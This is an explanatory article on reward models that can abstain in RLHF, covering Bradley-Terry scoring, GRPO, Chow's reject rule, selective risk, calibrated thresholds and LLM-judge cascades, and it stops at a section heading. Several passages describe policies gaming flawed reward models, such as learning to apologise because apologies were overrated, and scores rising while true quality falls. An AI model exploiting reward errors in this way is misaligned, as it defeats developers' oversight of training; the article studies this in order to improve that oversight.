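# Reward models that can abstain, and what abstention means for human oversight

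## What a reward model does and what it means for it to abstain

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models toward qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or tone. People compare pairs of responses, and a separate model, called the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. Its output then guides the training of the language model, which is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever assigns probabilities to actions (here, the possible responses to a prompt). An ordinary reward model returns a number for every text it receives, but one with a reject option sometimes abstains, meaning that it returns no number.

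Reward models exist because people don't have time to grade everything an AI system does in training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained software to play Atari games and move simulated robots, which can take thousands of hours of practice. Contractors compared clips one or two seconds long, covering less than 1% of what the software did, and a reward model trained on their comparisons graded the rest. Language models pose the same problem, so people judge a sample of their outputs and the reward model grades the others. Abstention matters for human oversight because it might show which of those unseen outputs most need human review.

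### From comparisons to scores

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a collection of conversations between 1,500 people in 75 countries and 21 language models. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking the latest sources, and the person preferred that answer. Choices like this are easier to collect than ideal answers, since most people find it easier to pick the better of two responses than to write an ideal one.

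To build a reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number, the score r. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links scores to choices:

P(first better) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the Ramaphosa answer scores 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The predicted chance that a person prefers the Ramaphosa answer is then σ(2.0 − 0.5), or about 82%. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. Here the loss is 0.20 if the person picked the Ramaphosa answer and 1.70 if they picked the Zuma answer. A reward model that compares two responses in this way is also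 called a preference model.

A score of 2.0 does not mean that a response is good, because scores and labels are both relative. Adding 10 to both scores in the formula leaves the 82% unchanged. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the "chosen" answer in preference data is often not correct, only better than the alternative shown.

### From scores to a changed policy

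Several algorithms use a reward model's scores to update the policy. One of the easiest to understand is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy generates a group of responses to one prompt (64 in the original experiments), and the reward model scores each. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average score from each response's score to get that response's advantage. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

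If four responses score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −0.5, their average is 0.75 and their advantages are 1.25, 0.25, −0.25 and −1.25. Training makes the first two more likely and the last two less likely, even though the third scored above zero. As *OR Else* (2026) explains, a positive advantage means only that a response scored above its group's mean, so training still makes the least bad response in a bad group more likely. The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. A later variant, Dr. GRPO, drops this step because it inflates the updates for prompts whose responses score nearly the same.

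A second term holds the policy back. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, typically the policy as it stood before this stage of training, and the algorithm maximises

expected reward − τ × KL(policy ‖ reference)

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. Liu and colleagues give the exact optimum: each response ends up with its reference probability multiplied by e^(r/τ), up to a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. With τ at 0.5, one extra point of score makes a response about 7.4 times more likely relative to its rivals. The multiplication is the same whether the response earned the point or the reward model gave it by mistake. A stronger penalty shrinks the effect of mistakes, and it shrinks the effect of correct scores along with them.

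### Why a forced score is a problem

A reward model is trained on responses that people labelled, often from earlier models, but the policy being optimised soon writes different ones. The reward model predicts preferences less well on these new responses than on ones like its training data, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a reward-model generalization gap. Optimisation can make this gap worse than ageing data alone would. Liu and colleagues explain that even if a reward model is accurate on average over the comparisons people made, optimisation can concentrate on the responses where its error is largest, because overrated responses get high scores.

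Even a small flaw in a reward model can mislead the policy trained on it. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A policy trained on those scores can score higher by apologising, whatever the question. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) summarises earlier work by Gao and colleagues that measured the general pattern. As training moved the policy further from its starting point, the reward model's scores kept rising, but the scores from a stronger reward model, used as a proxy for the truth, rose at first and then fell.

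The training algorithm does not protect against errors in the reward model's scores. *DeepSeekMath* acknowledges that existing methods "fully **TRUST**" the reward signal, and notes that about 20% of the labels in one carefully annotated dataset of mathematical reasoning were wrong. In that work, the reward model was also retrained on the policy's newer responses as training went on. This narrows the gap between those responses and the reward model's training data, but the reward model still cannot withhold a score between updates.

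Some scorers stay reliable despite drift. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tested an LLM judge, a language model prompted to estimate the probability that an answer was correct. The researchers calibrated the judge once, on answers from four other models, then froze it while a small policy trained against it. Over 25,600 of the policy's own answers, the judge's probabilities differed from the observed frequency of correct answers by 0.074 on average, compared with 0.141 for another judge built on the same underlying model. Its average reward never rose above the policy's true accuracy. The questions had an answer key, which preferences about tone or helpfulness lack, but the result shows that a judge that scores every response can stay reliable through at least one training run. The argument for abstention is that developers seldom know in advance whether their own scorer will stay reliable.

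### The reject option

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) defines a model with a reject option as a predictor h paired with a rejector that decides when to use h's output. Given an input x, the model returns h(x) if the rejector accepts and the symbol ∅ if it does not. For a reward model, h(x) is a score or a preference probability, and ∅ means that the training algorithm receives neither.

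*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes a simple rejector for classifiers, which accepts a prediction only if its largest probability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, the preference model above would accept its comparison between Ramaphosa and Zuma, which has a probability of 0.82. It would abstain on a pair whose scores differ by 0.4, because that difference gives a probability of only 0.60. Raising the threshold should leave fewer errors among the accepted predictions, but the model would also accept fewer predictions.

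The idea of abstaining predates language models. C. K. Chow and Martin Hellman both studied it in 1970, and Chow worked out when abstaining is the best choice, given how bad an error would be. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) traces the idea from Chow to work in the 2010s on "selective classification", which compares systems at the same coverage, the share of cases they decide.

Hendrickx and colleagues separate two reasons to reject an input. In ambiguous cases, the model cannot recover the right answer from the input, as when people split evenly over two poems. In novel cases, the input is too unlike the training data. This distinction is similar but not identical to the one between aleatoric uncertainty (noise and real disagreement in human judgments) and epistemic uncertainty (too little data). The two cases need different rejectors. A threshold on the preference probability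 can catch an even split, but nothing in the Bradley–Terry formula prevents a reward model from producing 0.99 on a kind of text that was absent from its training data. Detecting novel inputs requires a rejector that compares them with the training data, which can run before the predictor and independently of it.

RLHF practice already includes a crude form of abstention. Developers cap the length of responses, and the reward model can produce unpredictable scores for answers cut off mid-sentence. Lambert describes the usual remedy, which is to score only the responses that ended on their own and assign the rest a penalty. For truncated answers, the policy therefore receives a value that someone chose by hand instead of a score from the reward model.

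### Four things that are not abstention

A low score is evidence against a response. The response that scored −0.5 in the group of four had an advantage of −1.25, so training made it less likely. If the reward model had abstained, the algorithm would have had no evidence for or against that response and no score from which to compute an advantage. Choosing a number to use instead, called the fallback reward, is a separate decision with its own consequences.

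A tie is a judgment that two responses are equally good, which is different from being unable to compare them. Christiano and colleagues let contractors report either one when comparing pairs of clips. They kept ties in the training data with half the weight on each clip, which pulls the clips' scores together, and left out pairs that contractors couldn't compare. The trained reward model's predicted probability doesn't preserve this distinction, since 0.5 may reflect two equally good responses or too little information to compare them. A rejector that uses only that probability will abstain in both cases.

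Labellers may also reject every response. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) builds a reward model that includes this choice, called the outside option, a term from the economics of consumer choice. The score of "none of these" is fixed at zero, so the probability that a labeller chooses a given response is e^r / (1 + the sum of e^r over all the responses shown), and a score above zero means the response is acceptable. Suppose two responses score −1 and −2. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a 73% chance that a person prefers the first to the second, and the outside-option formula adds a 67% chance that the person would reject both. The reward model has not abstained here, because it has ranked the responses and also predicted, with fair confidence, that a labeller would reject both. Earlier work discarded this information. For example, the public dataset HelpSteer2-Preference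 offered labellers the option "Neither response is valid", but its makers excluded those samples before training.

Rho and Lee wanted to use the anchored zero in best-of-N sampling, in which a system generates N responses and shows the user the one with the highest score. On 1,000 film-review prompts, the number of unacceptable winners that the reward model had approved rose from 104 with one sample to 210 with 32, because more samples give more chances for a bad response to receive a mistakenly high score. They reduced the 210 to 63 by generating 16 responses at a time, at most twice, and requiring a higher score as the number of responses grew. The average quality of the winners fell from 0.486 to 0.466 on a scale from −1 to 1. These results are weak evidence about other settings, because a sentiment classifier with added random noise stood in for the human labellers and the language model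 had only 270 million parameters. When no response passes, the system may show the user nothing, but the reward model has still scored every candidate.

In much of the literature, "abstention" means that a policy declines to answer. The grader in that work always gives a verdict, and "I don't know" is one of the responses it grades. The simplest scheme, which *TIAR* (2026) takes from an earlier method called TruthRL, gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. If the policy has probability p of being right, the expected reward for answering is 2p − 1, so declining is better when p is below one half. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes this cut-off adjustable by giving 1 − τ for a correct answer and −τ for a wrong one. Here τ is the confidence required to answer, not the strength of the KL penalty as it was earlier. At τ = 0.85, a correct answer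 gets 0.15 and a wrong one gets −0.85. *Abstain-R1* (2026) gives a base reward of 0.3 for "I don't know" on questions that have no answer and penalises it on questions that do.

All three schemes check answers against a reference, but a learned reward model can also favour declining to answer. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) took questions about Australian criminal law, removed the passage containing the answer from the supplied documents, and labelled an admission of insufficient evidence as better than an invented answer. In one example, the question is what sentence the accused received. The preferred response is "The provided context is insufficient to answer this question", and the rejected one asserts five years' imprisonment. The reward model must score both responses, and it passes if the admission scores higher.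 It cannot withhold a score when it is unable to determine whether the documents contain the answer.

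## When to abstain: error costs, coverage and statistical guarantees

A reward model that can abstain needs a threshold for abstaining, and the right one depends on how harmful a wrong verdict is compared with no verdict. Developers who can quantify both harms can calculate the threshold directly. Those who can't may instead choose a tolerable error rate and use human-labelled comparisons to search for a threshold that achieves it.

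### Chow's rule

Chow's rule for known costs, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), is easy to derive for comparisons. Suppose a preference model assigns probability p to the first response being better. If it gives a verdict, it should pick the likelier winner, and that verdict will be wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p), the smaller of the two numbers. Let a wrong verdict cost 1, a correct one nothing and an abstention c. A verdict then has an expected cost of min(p, 1 − p), while an abstention costs c for certain. Abstaining is cheaper when

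min(p, 1 − p) > c

The left side never exceeds one half, so the model should never abstain if the penalty for abstaining is at least half the penalty for an error.

At c = 0.2, the model should abstain whenever p lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39, between two scores gives a probability of exactly 0.8, so the model abstains when the scores differ by less than that. The scores of the answers naming Ramaphosa and Zuma differed by 1.5, just enough for a verdict. For other values of c, the required gap is ln((1 − c)/c). At c = 0.1, where the penalty for abstaining is smaller, the gap must reach 2.20, so the model would abstain on the same pair.

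Hendrickx and colleagues allow separate costs for correct predictions, rejections and mispredictions. If correct verdicts are free, only the ratio of the other two costs matters. Suppose a human review costs $2 and a wrong verdict does $10 of damage. Then the ratio c is 0.2, assuming the reviewer is always right. A less reliable reviewer makes abstention more expensive.

The $10 is the hard figure to estimate. One wrong comparison barely changes a policy, but the same mistake repeated over thousands of prompts can train it to behave badly, and there is no standard price for that. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, raise the same objection to cost-based rules in general. They give the example of a self-driving car that hands control back to its driver, where it is hard to say how bad one handover is relative to one driving error.

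### When the probabilities are wrong

Chow's rule also assumes that p is the true probability. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) describes his work as a solution for the case where the underlying distributions are fully known. A preference model only estimates p, but the rule still works if the estimates are calibrated, meaning that the model's verdict is right in 80% of the comparisons where it reports 80% confidence.

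Chow showed that the error rate can be calculated without labels from the share of cases rejected at each threshold, but this works only if the reported probabilities are calibrated. For example, if c rises from 0.20 to 0.21, the newly accepted verdicts each have an error probability between 20% and 21%. Adding up the expected errors from each such step gives the total error rate.

Suppose a preference model is overconfident because its score gaps are twice as large as they should be. A gap of 1.39 then looks like 80% but corresponds to a true probability of σ(0.69), or 67%. The expected cost of that verdict is 0.33, compared with 0.2 for abstaining. The correct cut-off is a gap of 2.77, where the model's stated probability is 94%, so the model should abstain when the gap is between 1.39 and 2.77. Doubling the threshold restores Chow's rule in this case, but the remedy is harder when the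 model is overconfident about only some kinds of cases. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that when the probabilities contain errors, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections, and proposes separate thresholds for separate classes.

With a real reward model, the same score gap can be reliable on one benchmark and much less reliable on another. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested Skywork-Reward-V2, which scores each response separately. They accepted its verdict when the two scores differed by at least 4 and otherwise used the verdict of GPT-6, a much more expensive LLM judge. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 4 means a 98% probability that the higher-scored response is better. On 1,340 pairs from RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, the reward model decided 76%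 of pairs, and the combination was 2.8 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone. On 270 pairs from JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct and the topics include mathematics and code, the reward model decided 91 pairs, and the combination was 6.7 points, or 18 pairs, less accurate than GPT-6 alone. At least 18 of the 91 verdicts accepted from the reward model (about 20%) were therefore wrong, compared with the 2% or less that the formula implies.

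LLM judges are overconfident too. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) compared the probability that GPT-4-turbo assigned to its preferred answer with how often people agreed. On AlpacaEval, a set of chat responses, the judge agreed with people on 72% of comparisons. Its confidence differed from the observed agreement by 22 percentage points on average, and was mostly too high. The average gap for the much smaller Mistral-7B was 37 points.

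### Coverage and selective risk

When developers can't trust the probabilities or price the errors, they can describe an abstaining model by how often it decides and how often those decisions are wrong. El-Yaniv and Wiener define both quantities with a function g(x), which is 1 if the system accepts case x and 0 if it abstains:

coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[loss × g(x)] / coverage

E is the average over the distribution the cases come from. With a loss of 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, selective risk is the error rate among accepted verdicts. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve.

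The table shows an invented example in which a preference model has judged 1,000 comparisons, sorted into four bands by confidence. From the fourth column on, each row gives the results of accepting that band and every band above it.

| Confidence | Comparisons | Errors in band | Coverage | Errors accepted | Selective risk | Total cost at c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 400 | 16 (4%) | 40% | 16 | 4.0% | 136 |
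| High | 300 | 30 (10%) | 70% | 46 | 6.6% | 106 |
| Medium | 200 | 50 (25%) | 90% | 96 | 10.7% | 116 |
| Low | 100 | 45 (45%) | 100% | 141 | 14.1% | 141 |

Withholding the least confident tenth cuts the error rate from 14.1% to 10.7%, and withholding the next fifth cuts it to 6.6%. The 300 comparisons withheld in total contain 95 errors, two thirds of all errors, but also 205 correct verdicts. Chow's rule with c = 0.2 still gives 70% coverage, because it withholds every band whose own error rate is above 20%. As the final column shows, 70% coverage also has the lowest total cost.

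The alternative is to fix a maximum selective risk and accept as many verdicts as possible without exceeding it, which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) calls the bounded-improvement model. The two approaches can disagree about individual cases. With a 10% limit, the preference model could accept the top two bands and 160 comparisons from the medium band, for 86% coverage. Each of those 160 verdicts has a 25% chance of being wrong, but they are accepted because the limit applies to the average, which the 400 very reliable verdicts at the top bring down. A developer who cares about the worst accepted verdicts should check the error rate of the last band admitted as well as the overall rate.

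Researchers use the area under the risk–coverage curve to compare two confidence measures without choosing a threshold. A lower area is better. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calculates it for N cases by sorting them from most to least confident, finding the error rate among the top 1, the top 2 and so on up to all N, and averaging the N results. In the example, the area is about 0.063 if errors are spread evenly within each band. Random confidence scores would give 0.141 on average, the same as the overall error rate, and a perfect ordering, with all 141 errors at the bottom, would give about 0.010. Errors made with high confidence add most to the area because they remain among the accepted verdicts at almost every threshold. For a large set, an error at the 99th percentile of confidence adds between six and seven times as much as one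 at the median.

The area depends only on the order of the cases. Luo and colleagues stress that good ordering and good calibration are different properties. A preference model that assigned 85.9% confidence to every comparison in the table would be perfectly calibrated, but no threshold could separate its errors from its correct verdicts. A model that assigned 99% to every correct verdict and 98% to every wrong one would be badly calibrated, but a threshold between those values would separate them perfectly. Such a threshold can be chosen from labelled data because this requires only good ordering, whereas Chow's rule also requires calibration.

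That ordering has a theoretical limit. El-Yaniv and Wiener asked whether a system could avoid all errors by abstaining often enough, assuming labels without noise. Their strategy answers only when every classifier consistent with the training data gives the same answer. If the number of possible classifiers is finite, the strategy makes no errors and its coverage approaches 100% as data accumulates. But there are infinitely many linear classifiers, and for these they construct a distribution on which any error-free system has to abstain on every input. Human preferences are also noisy, so developers have to tolerate some errors to get any coverage.

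### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

The error rates in the table come from 1,000 labelled comparisons. A reward model will judge many thousands more, and its error rate on those might be higher. Statistical methods can bound the difference in four steps.

Developers first collect a calibration set of human-labeled comparisons. These are of the kind the reward model will judge, and none were used in training. Developers also choose a target α for selective risk and a tolerance δ, the acceptable probability that the procedure's threshold misses the target. Geifman and El-Yaniv used 0.001 for δ, and later work on judges uses 0.05 or 0.1.

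Next they take one candidate threshold and count the accepted verdicts and the errors among them. If 20 of 500 accepted verdicts are wrong, the observed error rate is 4%. The true rate could be higher, because the sample may contain unusually few errors by chance.

The third step accounts for luck in the sample by computing an upper bound on the true error rate. If the true rate were R, the number of errors in 500 independent verdicts would follow a binomial distribution. The upper bound, often called the Clopper-Pearson bound, is the largest R at which 20 or fewer errors would still occur with probability at least δ. For δ = 0.05 it is about 5.8%, so this threshold would pass a target of 6% and fail a target of 5%. Smaller samples give looser bounds. Two errors in 50 is also a rate of 4%, but the bound is about 12%. At the same δ, certifying an error rate of at most 5% takes at least 59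 accepted verdicts, even with no errors, and certifying at most 1% takes 299.

The last step, choosing among thresholds, can invalidate the guarantee without developers noticing. Each bound has a 5% chance of being too low, so if developers test many thresholds and keep the passing one with the highest coverage, it may have passed by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv correct for this by dividing δ among the thresholds tested. Their algorithm finds a threshold by binary search, which takes about log₂ m tests for m labelled examples. With 5,000 examples that is 13 tests, so each one must pass at a thirteenth of the original δ.

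Jung and colleagues test the thresholds in a fixed order, so they don't have to divide δ among the tests. They start with the strictest threshold, move to looser ones, and stop at the first whose bound exceeds the target, keeping the last one that passed. The procedure can end on a threshold whose true error rate is above the target only if the first such threshold passes, and the chance of that is at most δ. A developer who continues to looser thresholds after a failure loses this guarantee.

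Testing the strictest thresholds first has a practical drawback, because they accept the fewest cases. If the first threshold accepts 30 verdicts and all are right, the bound on the error rate is still 9.5%, so a search with a target of 5% would stop there without finding a usable threshold. Developers can avoid this by starting at a threshold that accepts more cases, as long as they choose it before they look at the labels.

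Suppose the table above came from a calibration set of 1,000 labels and the target error rate was 12%. Accepting the top band gives an upper bound of about 6.0% on the error rate, and accepting the top two gives 8.3%, so both pass. Adding the medium band brings the observed error rate to 10.7%, which is under the target, but the bound rises to 12.5%, which is over it, so the search stops at 70% coverage. With many more labels and the same observed error rate, the bound would be low enough to accept the medium band too, which would add 20 points of coverage.

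Geifman and El-Yaniv tested their version on image classifiers. One network was 93.5% accurate on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. When allowed to abstain, it met a 1% error target, with an error bound of 0.99%. It classified 79% of about 5,000 fresh images and got 0.92% of those wrong. People disagree far less about image labels than about preferences, so a reward model cannot reasonably be expected to reach coverage this high at a 1% error rate.

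### Guaranteed agreement with people

*Trust or Escalate* applies the method to LLM judges that compare pairs of responses. The user chooses a target agreement rate, such as 85%, and the procedure finds a threshold so that, with probability 1 − δ, accepted verdicts match the human label at least that often.

The guarantee holds for any confidence measure, but a poor one leads to more abstention. Jung and colleagues therefore replaced the judge's own probability with Simulated Annotators. They prompt the judge five times, each time with five examples of one particular annotator's past choices, and average the five sets of probabilities. Confidence is the highest average probability, so it falls when the simulated annotators disagree. For GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval, this cut the average gap between confidence and agreement from 22 points to under 10. It also made weaker judges usable. Mistral-7B's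 own probability ranked its correct verdicts slightly worse than chance, while the new measure ranked them better than chance.

When one judge abstains, another can take the case. In the paper's cascade, Mistral-7B judges first, GPT-3.5-turbo takes the cases on which it abstains, and GPT-4-turbo takes those that remain. Each judge has its own calibrated threshold, and the system abstains only if all three do.

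The researchers set δ to 0.1 and repeated each experiment 1,000 times, drawing a new set of 500 calibration examples each time. The table gives results for a target of 85% agreement on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots.

| Method | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, accepting verdicts it rates at 85% or more | 95.2% | 0.1% |
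| GPT-4, loosest threshold that met the target on the calibration set | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Three-judge cascade with the binomial bound | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Treating the judge's probabilities as accurate, as Chow's rule does, almost never met the target. Tuning the threshold on labelled data without a bound met it about half the time, as expected when aiming exactly at the target. With the bound, 91% of runs met the target, close to the 90% guaranteed by δ = 0.1. GPT-4 made only 17.5% of the accepted decisions. On summaries of Reddit posts, with a stricter target of 90%, 90.8% of runs met the target, and coverage was 55.7%.

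Even with cheap judges, the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair when it used five simulated annotators. Using one simulated annotator cut that to 0.66 times as much and lowered coverage only from 63.2% to 60.9%.

People disagreed somewhat more about the cases it withheld. When the researchers collected several new labels per comparison, an average of 82% of annotators sided with the majority on withheld cases and 90% on accepted ones, a statistically clear difference. But people still mostly agreed about the withheld cases, so an abstention here was weak evidence that a comparison had no right answer.

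### Looking for evidence before abstaining

Some abstentions happen because the judge lacks a fact. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) studies LLM judges that decide, without an answer key, whether an answer to a factual question is correct. The judge first gives a verdict from its own knowledge, and the system accepts it if the uncertainty is below a threshold t₁. Otherwise the system runs a web search, adds the top three results to the prompt and runs the judge again, accepting the new verdict if the uncertainty is below a second threshold t₂. If it isn't, the system abstains and marks the case for human review, though the experiments did not include that review.

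They tested small judges, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, on 2,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. With a 20% limit on errors, search greatly increased coverage. Llama-3.1-8B's coverage rose from 40% to 85% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 7% to 82% on Natural Questions. With a 5% limit, no judge decided more than 2% of the HotpotQA cases, with or without search.

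The paper's comparison experiments suggest that the retrieved evidence explains only part of the higher coverage, although the paper attributes the gain to it. For Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, coverage was 5% without search, 74% with it, and 57% when the researchers used the search prompt but left the space for results empty. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from this second prompt, and a developer might get some of it without searching the web. Simply asking the judge whether its first verdict was right brought coverage to only 7%.

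Badshah and colleagues prove that the binomial bound still holds when cases pass through two stages, as long as the pair of thresholds (t₁, t₂) is fixed in advance. Choosing the pair from the data is harder, because pairs have no single order from strict to loose and the sequential test doesn't carry over directly. The main results come from searching every pair, up to a million for 1,000 calibration examples, and keeping the one with the highest coverage. Strictly speaking, the guarantee does not cover a pair chosen this way, as the researchers acknowledge in an appendix. They report that with a full correction, coverage for Qwen3-8B at the 20% limit would fall from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA and from 82% to 5% on Natural Questions.

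The uncorrected coverage figure is probably closer to what is achievable, but it is supported by experiments rather than a proof. The correction is far too strict because it treats a million tests as unrelated, when neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same cases. Without it, average error rates still stayed under the limit in every configuration tested. Fixing a short list of threshold pairs before looking at the data would give most of the benefits of both approaches.

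### Escalating to a stronger judge

Li and colleagues studied a simpler arrangement with newer models. JEV is a commercial judge that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no explanation, which makes it fast and cheap. It costs $0.044 per 1,000 judgments, compared with about $12 for GPT-6. The researchers accepted JEV's verdict when its top probability reached a threshold and otherwise used GPT-6's. They showed JEV each pair in both orders and averaged the results, because the order can affect a judge's choice.

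The goal differs from that of *Trust or Escalate*. Every case eventually gets a verdict, and the threshold limits the combination's loss of accuracy to at most two percentage points compared with GPT-6 alone. This limit does not cover GPT-6's own errors.

The researchers chose a threshold of 0.9 using 96 labelled pairs and fixed it before testing on 1,610 other pairs from RewardBench and JudgeBench. JEV alone was right on 90.9% of these, GPT-6 on 92.5% and the combination on 93.4%, at 41% of GPT-6's cost. The combination can beat either judge alone because the two make mistakes on different pairs. It escalated 25% of RewardBench pairs and 65% of JudgeBench pairs, which are harder for JEV.

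Choosing the threshold this way proved fragile. With GPT-5.6 as the fallback, the same procedure gave a threshold of 0.7, and accuracy on JudgeBench fell 4.8 points below the fallback's, more than twice the tolerance. Only 32 of the 96 labelled pairs had come from JudgeBench. In simulations with GPT-6, picking the cheapest threshold whose observed loss was within two points led to a loss of more than two points on new pairs 40–50% of the time, however many labels there were. Requiring a lower confidence bound on the accuracy difference to stay within two points reduced this to about 5% with 96 labels. Setting separate thresholds for the two benchmarks reduced it to 0.6%. The bound is approximate and does not correct for trying several thresholds, so it is a good rule of thumb rather than a guarantee of the kind that Jung and colleagues prove.

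The stricter rule then passed a live test on two new sets of questions with objectively correct answers, under a protocol the researchers had fixed in advance. JEV scored 76.1% on the 570 pairs, against 90.2% for GPT-6. With 100 labelled pairs from each set, the rule gave thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99. The combined system escalated 74% of pairs, matched GPT-6's accuracy and saved a quarter of the cost. When the first judge is weak, as JEV was here, a well-chosen threshold preserves accuracy but loses most of the savings.

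Escalation can't correct mistakes that both judges make. JEV reported a probability of 1 on 2,332 judgments and was right on 97.8% of them. GPT-6 was right on the same items and wrong on the same items, with two exceptions, so escalating these judgments would have changed almost nothing. Some of the shared errors are probably faults in the benchmarks' labels, but a threshold on JEV's confidence would also miss the real errors.

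### What the guarantee covers

If new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration set, a calibrated threshold keeps the average error rate over all accepted verdicts at or below the target with probability at least 1 − δ. This probability is over random draws of the calibration set. With δ = 0.1, about one developer in ten could follow every step correctly and still get a threshold whose error rate is above the target, with no sign of the problem.

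The guarantee applies to the average error rate across accepted verdicts, not to each verdict. In the four-band example, the 6.6% error rate at 70% coverage combines verdicts with a 4% chance of being wrong and verdicts with a 10% chance. Whole categories can also have error rates above the average. Li and colleagues tested JEV on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies how elaborately the good and bad answers are written. At a confidence of 0.9 or more, JEV was wrong on 1.5% of pairs when the better answer was more elaborate and on 7.9% when the worse answer was more elaborate. If a calibration set contained few pairs of the harder kind, the overall guarantee would be valid but would give a misleading impression of how JEV handles them. When JEV had to check chatbot responses for false statements without any reference text, its confidence predicted its errors no better than chance, so no threshold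 would help there. A guarantee for each category requires a labelled calibration set for each.

"Error" means disagreement with the calibration labels, which may be unreliable. In the Chatbot Arena experiments, each label was one person's choice. In Badshah and colleagues' main experiments, it came from another language model, which compared each answer with a reference. When they counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference word for word, one judge's coverage on Natural Questions at a 15% error limit fell from 56% to zero. The judge's verdicts were the same, but many more of them counted as errors.

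The guarantee also does not ensure any minimum coverage. A judge that abstains on everything makes no errors, and a very weak judge can meet a strict target by abstaining on almost everything. A claim that a reward model has "guaranteed 95% accuracy" is therefore hard to interpret unless its coverage is also reported.

Finally, the guarantee no longer holds if the distribution changes. Suppose the reward model in the four-band example keeps the threshold for 70% coverage, but the new batch contains only 100 comparisons from the highest band and 300 from the next. The error rate among accepted verdicts rises from 6.6% to 8.5%, even though each band is as reliable as before. If the bands themselves become less reliable, the calibration data puts no upper limit on the error rate.

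Moderate changes after calibration may do little harm. Jung and colleagues calibrated their cascade on responses from one group of chatbots and tested it on responses from another, and it still met its targets in more than 90% of runs, with slightly lower coverage. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches three months later, when many of the top results had changed, and error rates stayed under the limit. Badshah and colleagues still advise recalibrating whenever the task, the judge or the model that writes the answers changes, and in reinforcement learning that model changes with every update.

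## How a reward model's uncertainty is measured

Suppose a preference model assigns p = 0.5 to two comparisons. The first is between two good poems that readers are evenly split on. The second is between a valid proof and a flawed one, in a field of mathematics absent from the training data. A threshold on p makes the model abstain on both, although the two cases need different remedies.

A reward model may give a probability of about 0.5 that one poem is better than another, and the same probability for a pair of proofs, for different reasons. Readers disagree about the poems, so labels from a thousand more readers would leave the probability at 0.5. This uncertainty is aleatoric, a category that also includes labellers' random mistakes. The uncertainty about the proofs is epistemic, because there is a right answer but the reward model lacked the data to learn it. Training on a thousand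 labels from specialists would move that probability close to 0 or 1.

*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, gives the standard formula for separating the two. Imagine many reward models that fit the training data about equally well. Let pₖ be the probability that model k assigns to the first response being better, and p̄ the average over all the models. Then

p̄(1 − p̄) = variance of pₖ + average of pₖ(1 − pₖ)

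The left side is the total uncertainty, the variance term is the epistemic part, and the last term is the aleatoric part. For the poems, every model assigns 0.5, so the formula gives 0.25 = 0 + 0.25. For the proofs, suppose half the models assign 0.99 and half assign 0.01. The average is again 0.5, so it doesn't distinguish the proofs from the poems, but the formula now gives 0.25 = 0.24 + 0.01.

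Many reward models do not even produce 0.5 for the poems. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. People clearly disagreed on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. In samples checked by hand, response length contributed to 38% and 44% of these disagreements, and errors in the responses to only 14% and 24%. One large reward model gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 0.84 when people agreed on a winner, and still 0.76 when most of them had called the pair a tie. Part of the cause may be that developers usually train on the majority's choice, which turns a 3–2 split into a win. But models that the researchers trained on every individual label also failed to separate contested pairs from agreed ones.

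### Why a single score has no well-defined uncertainty

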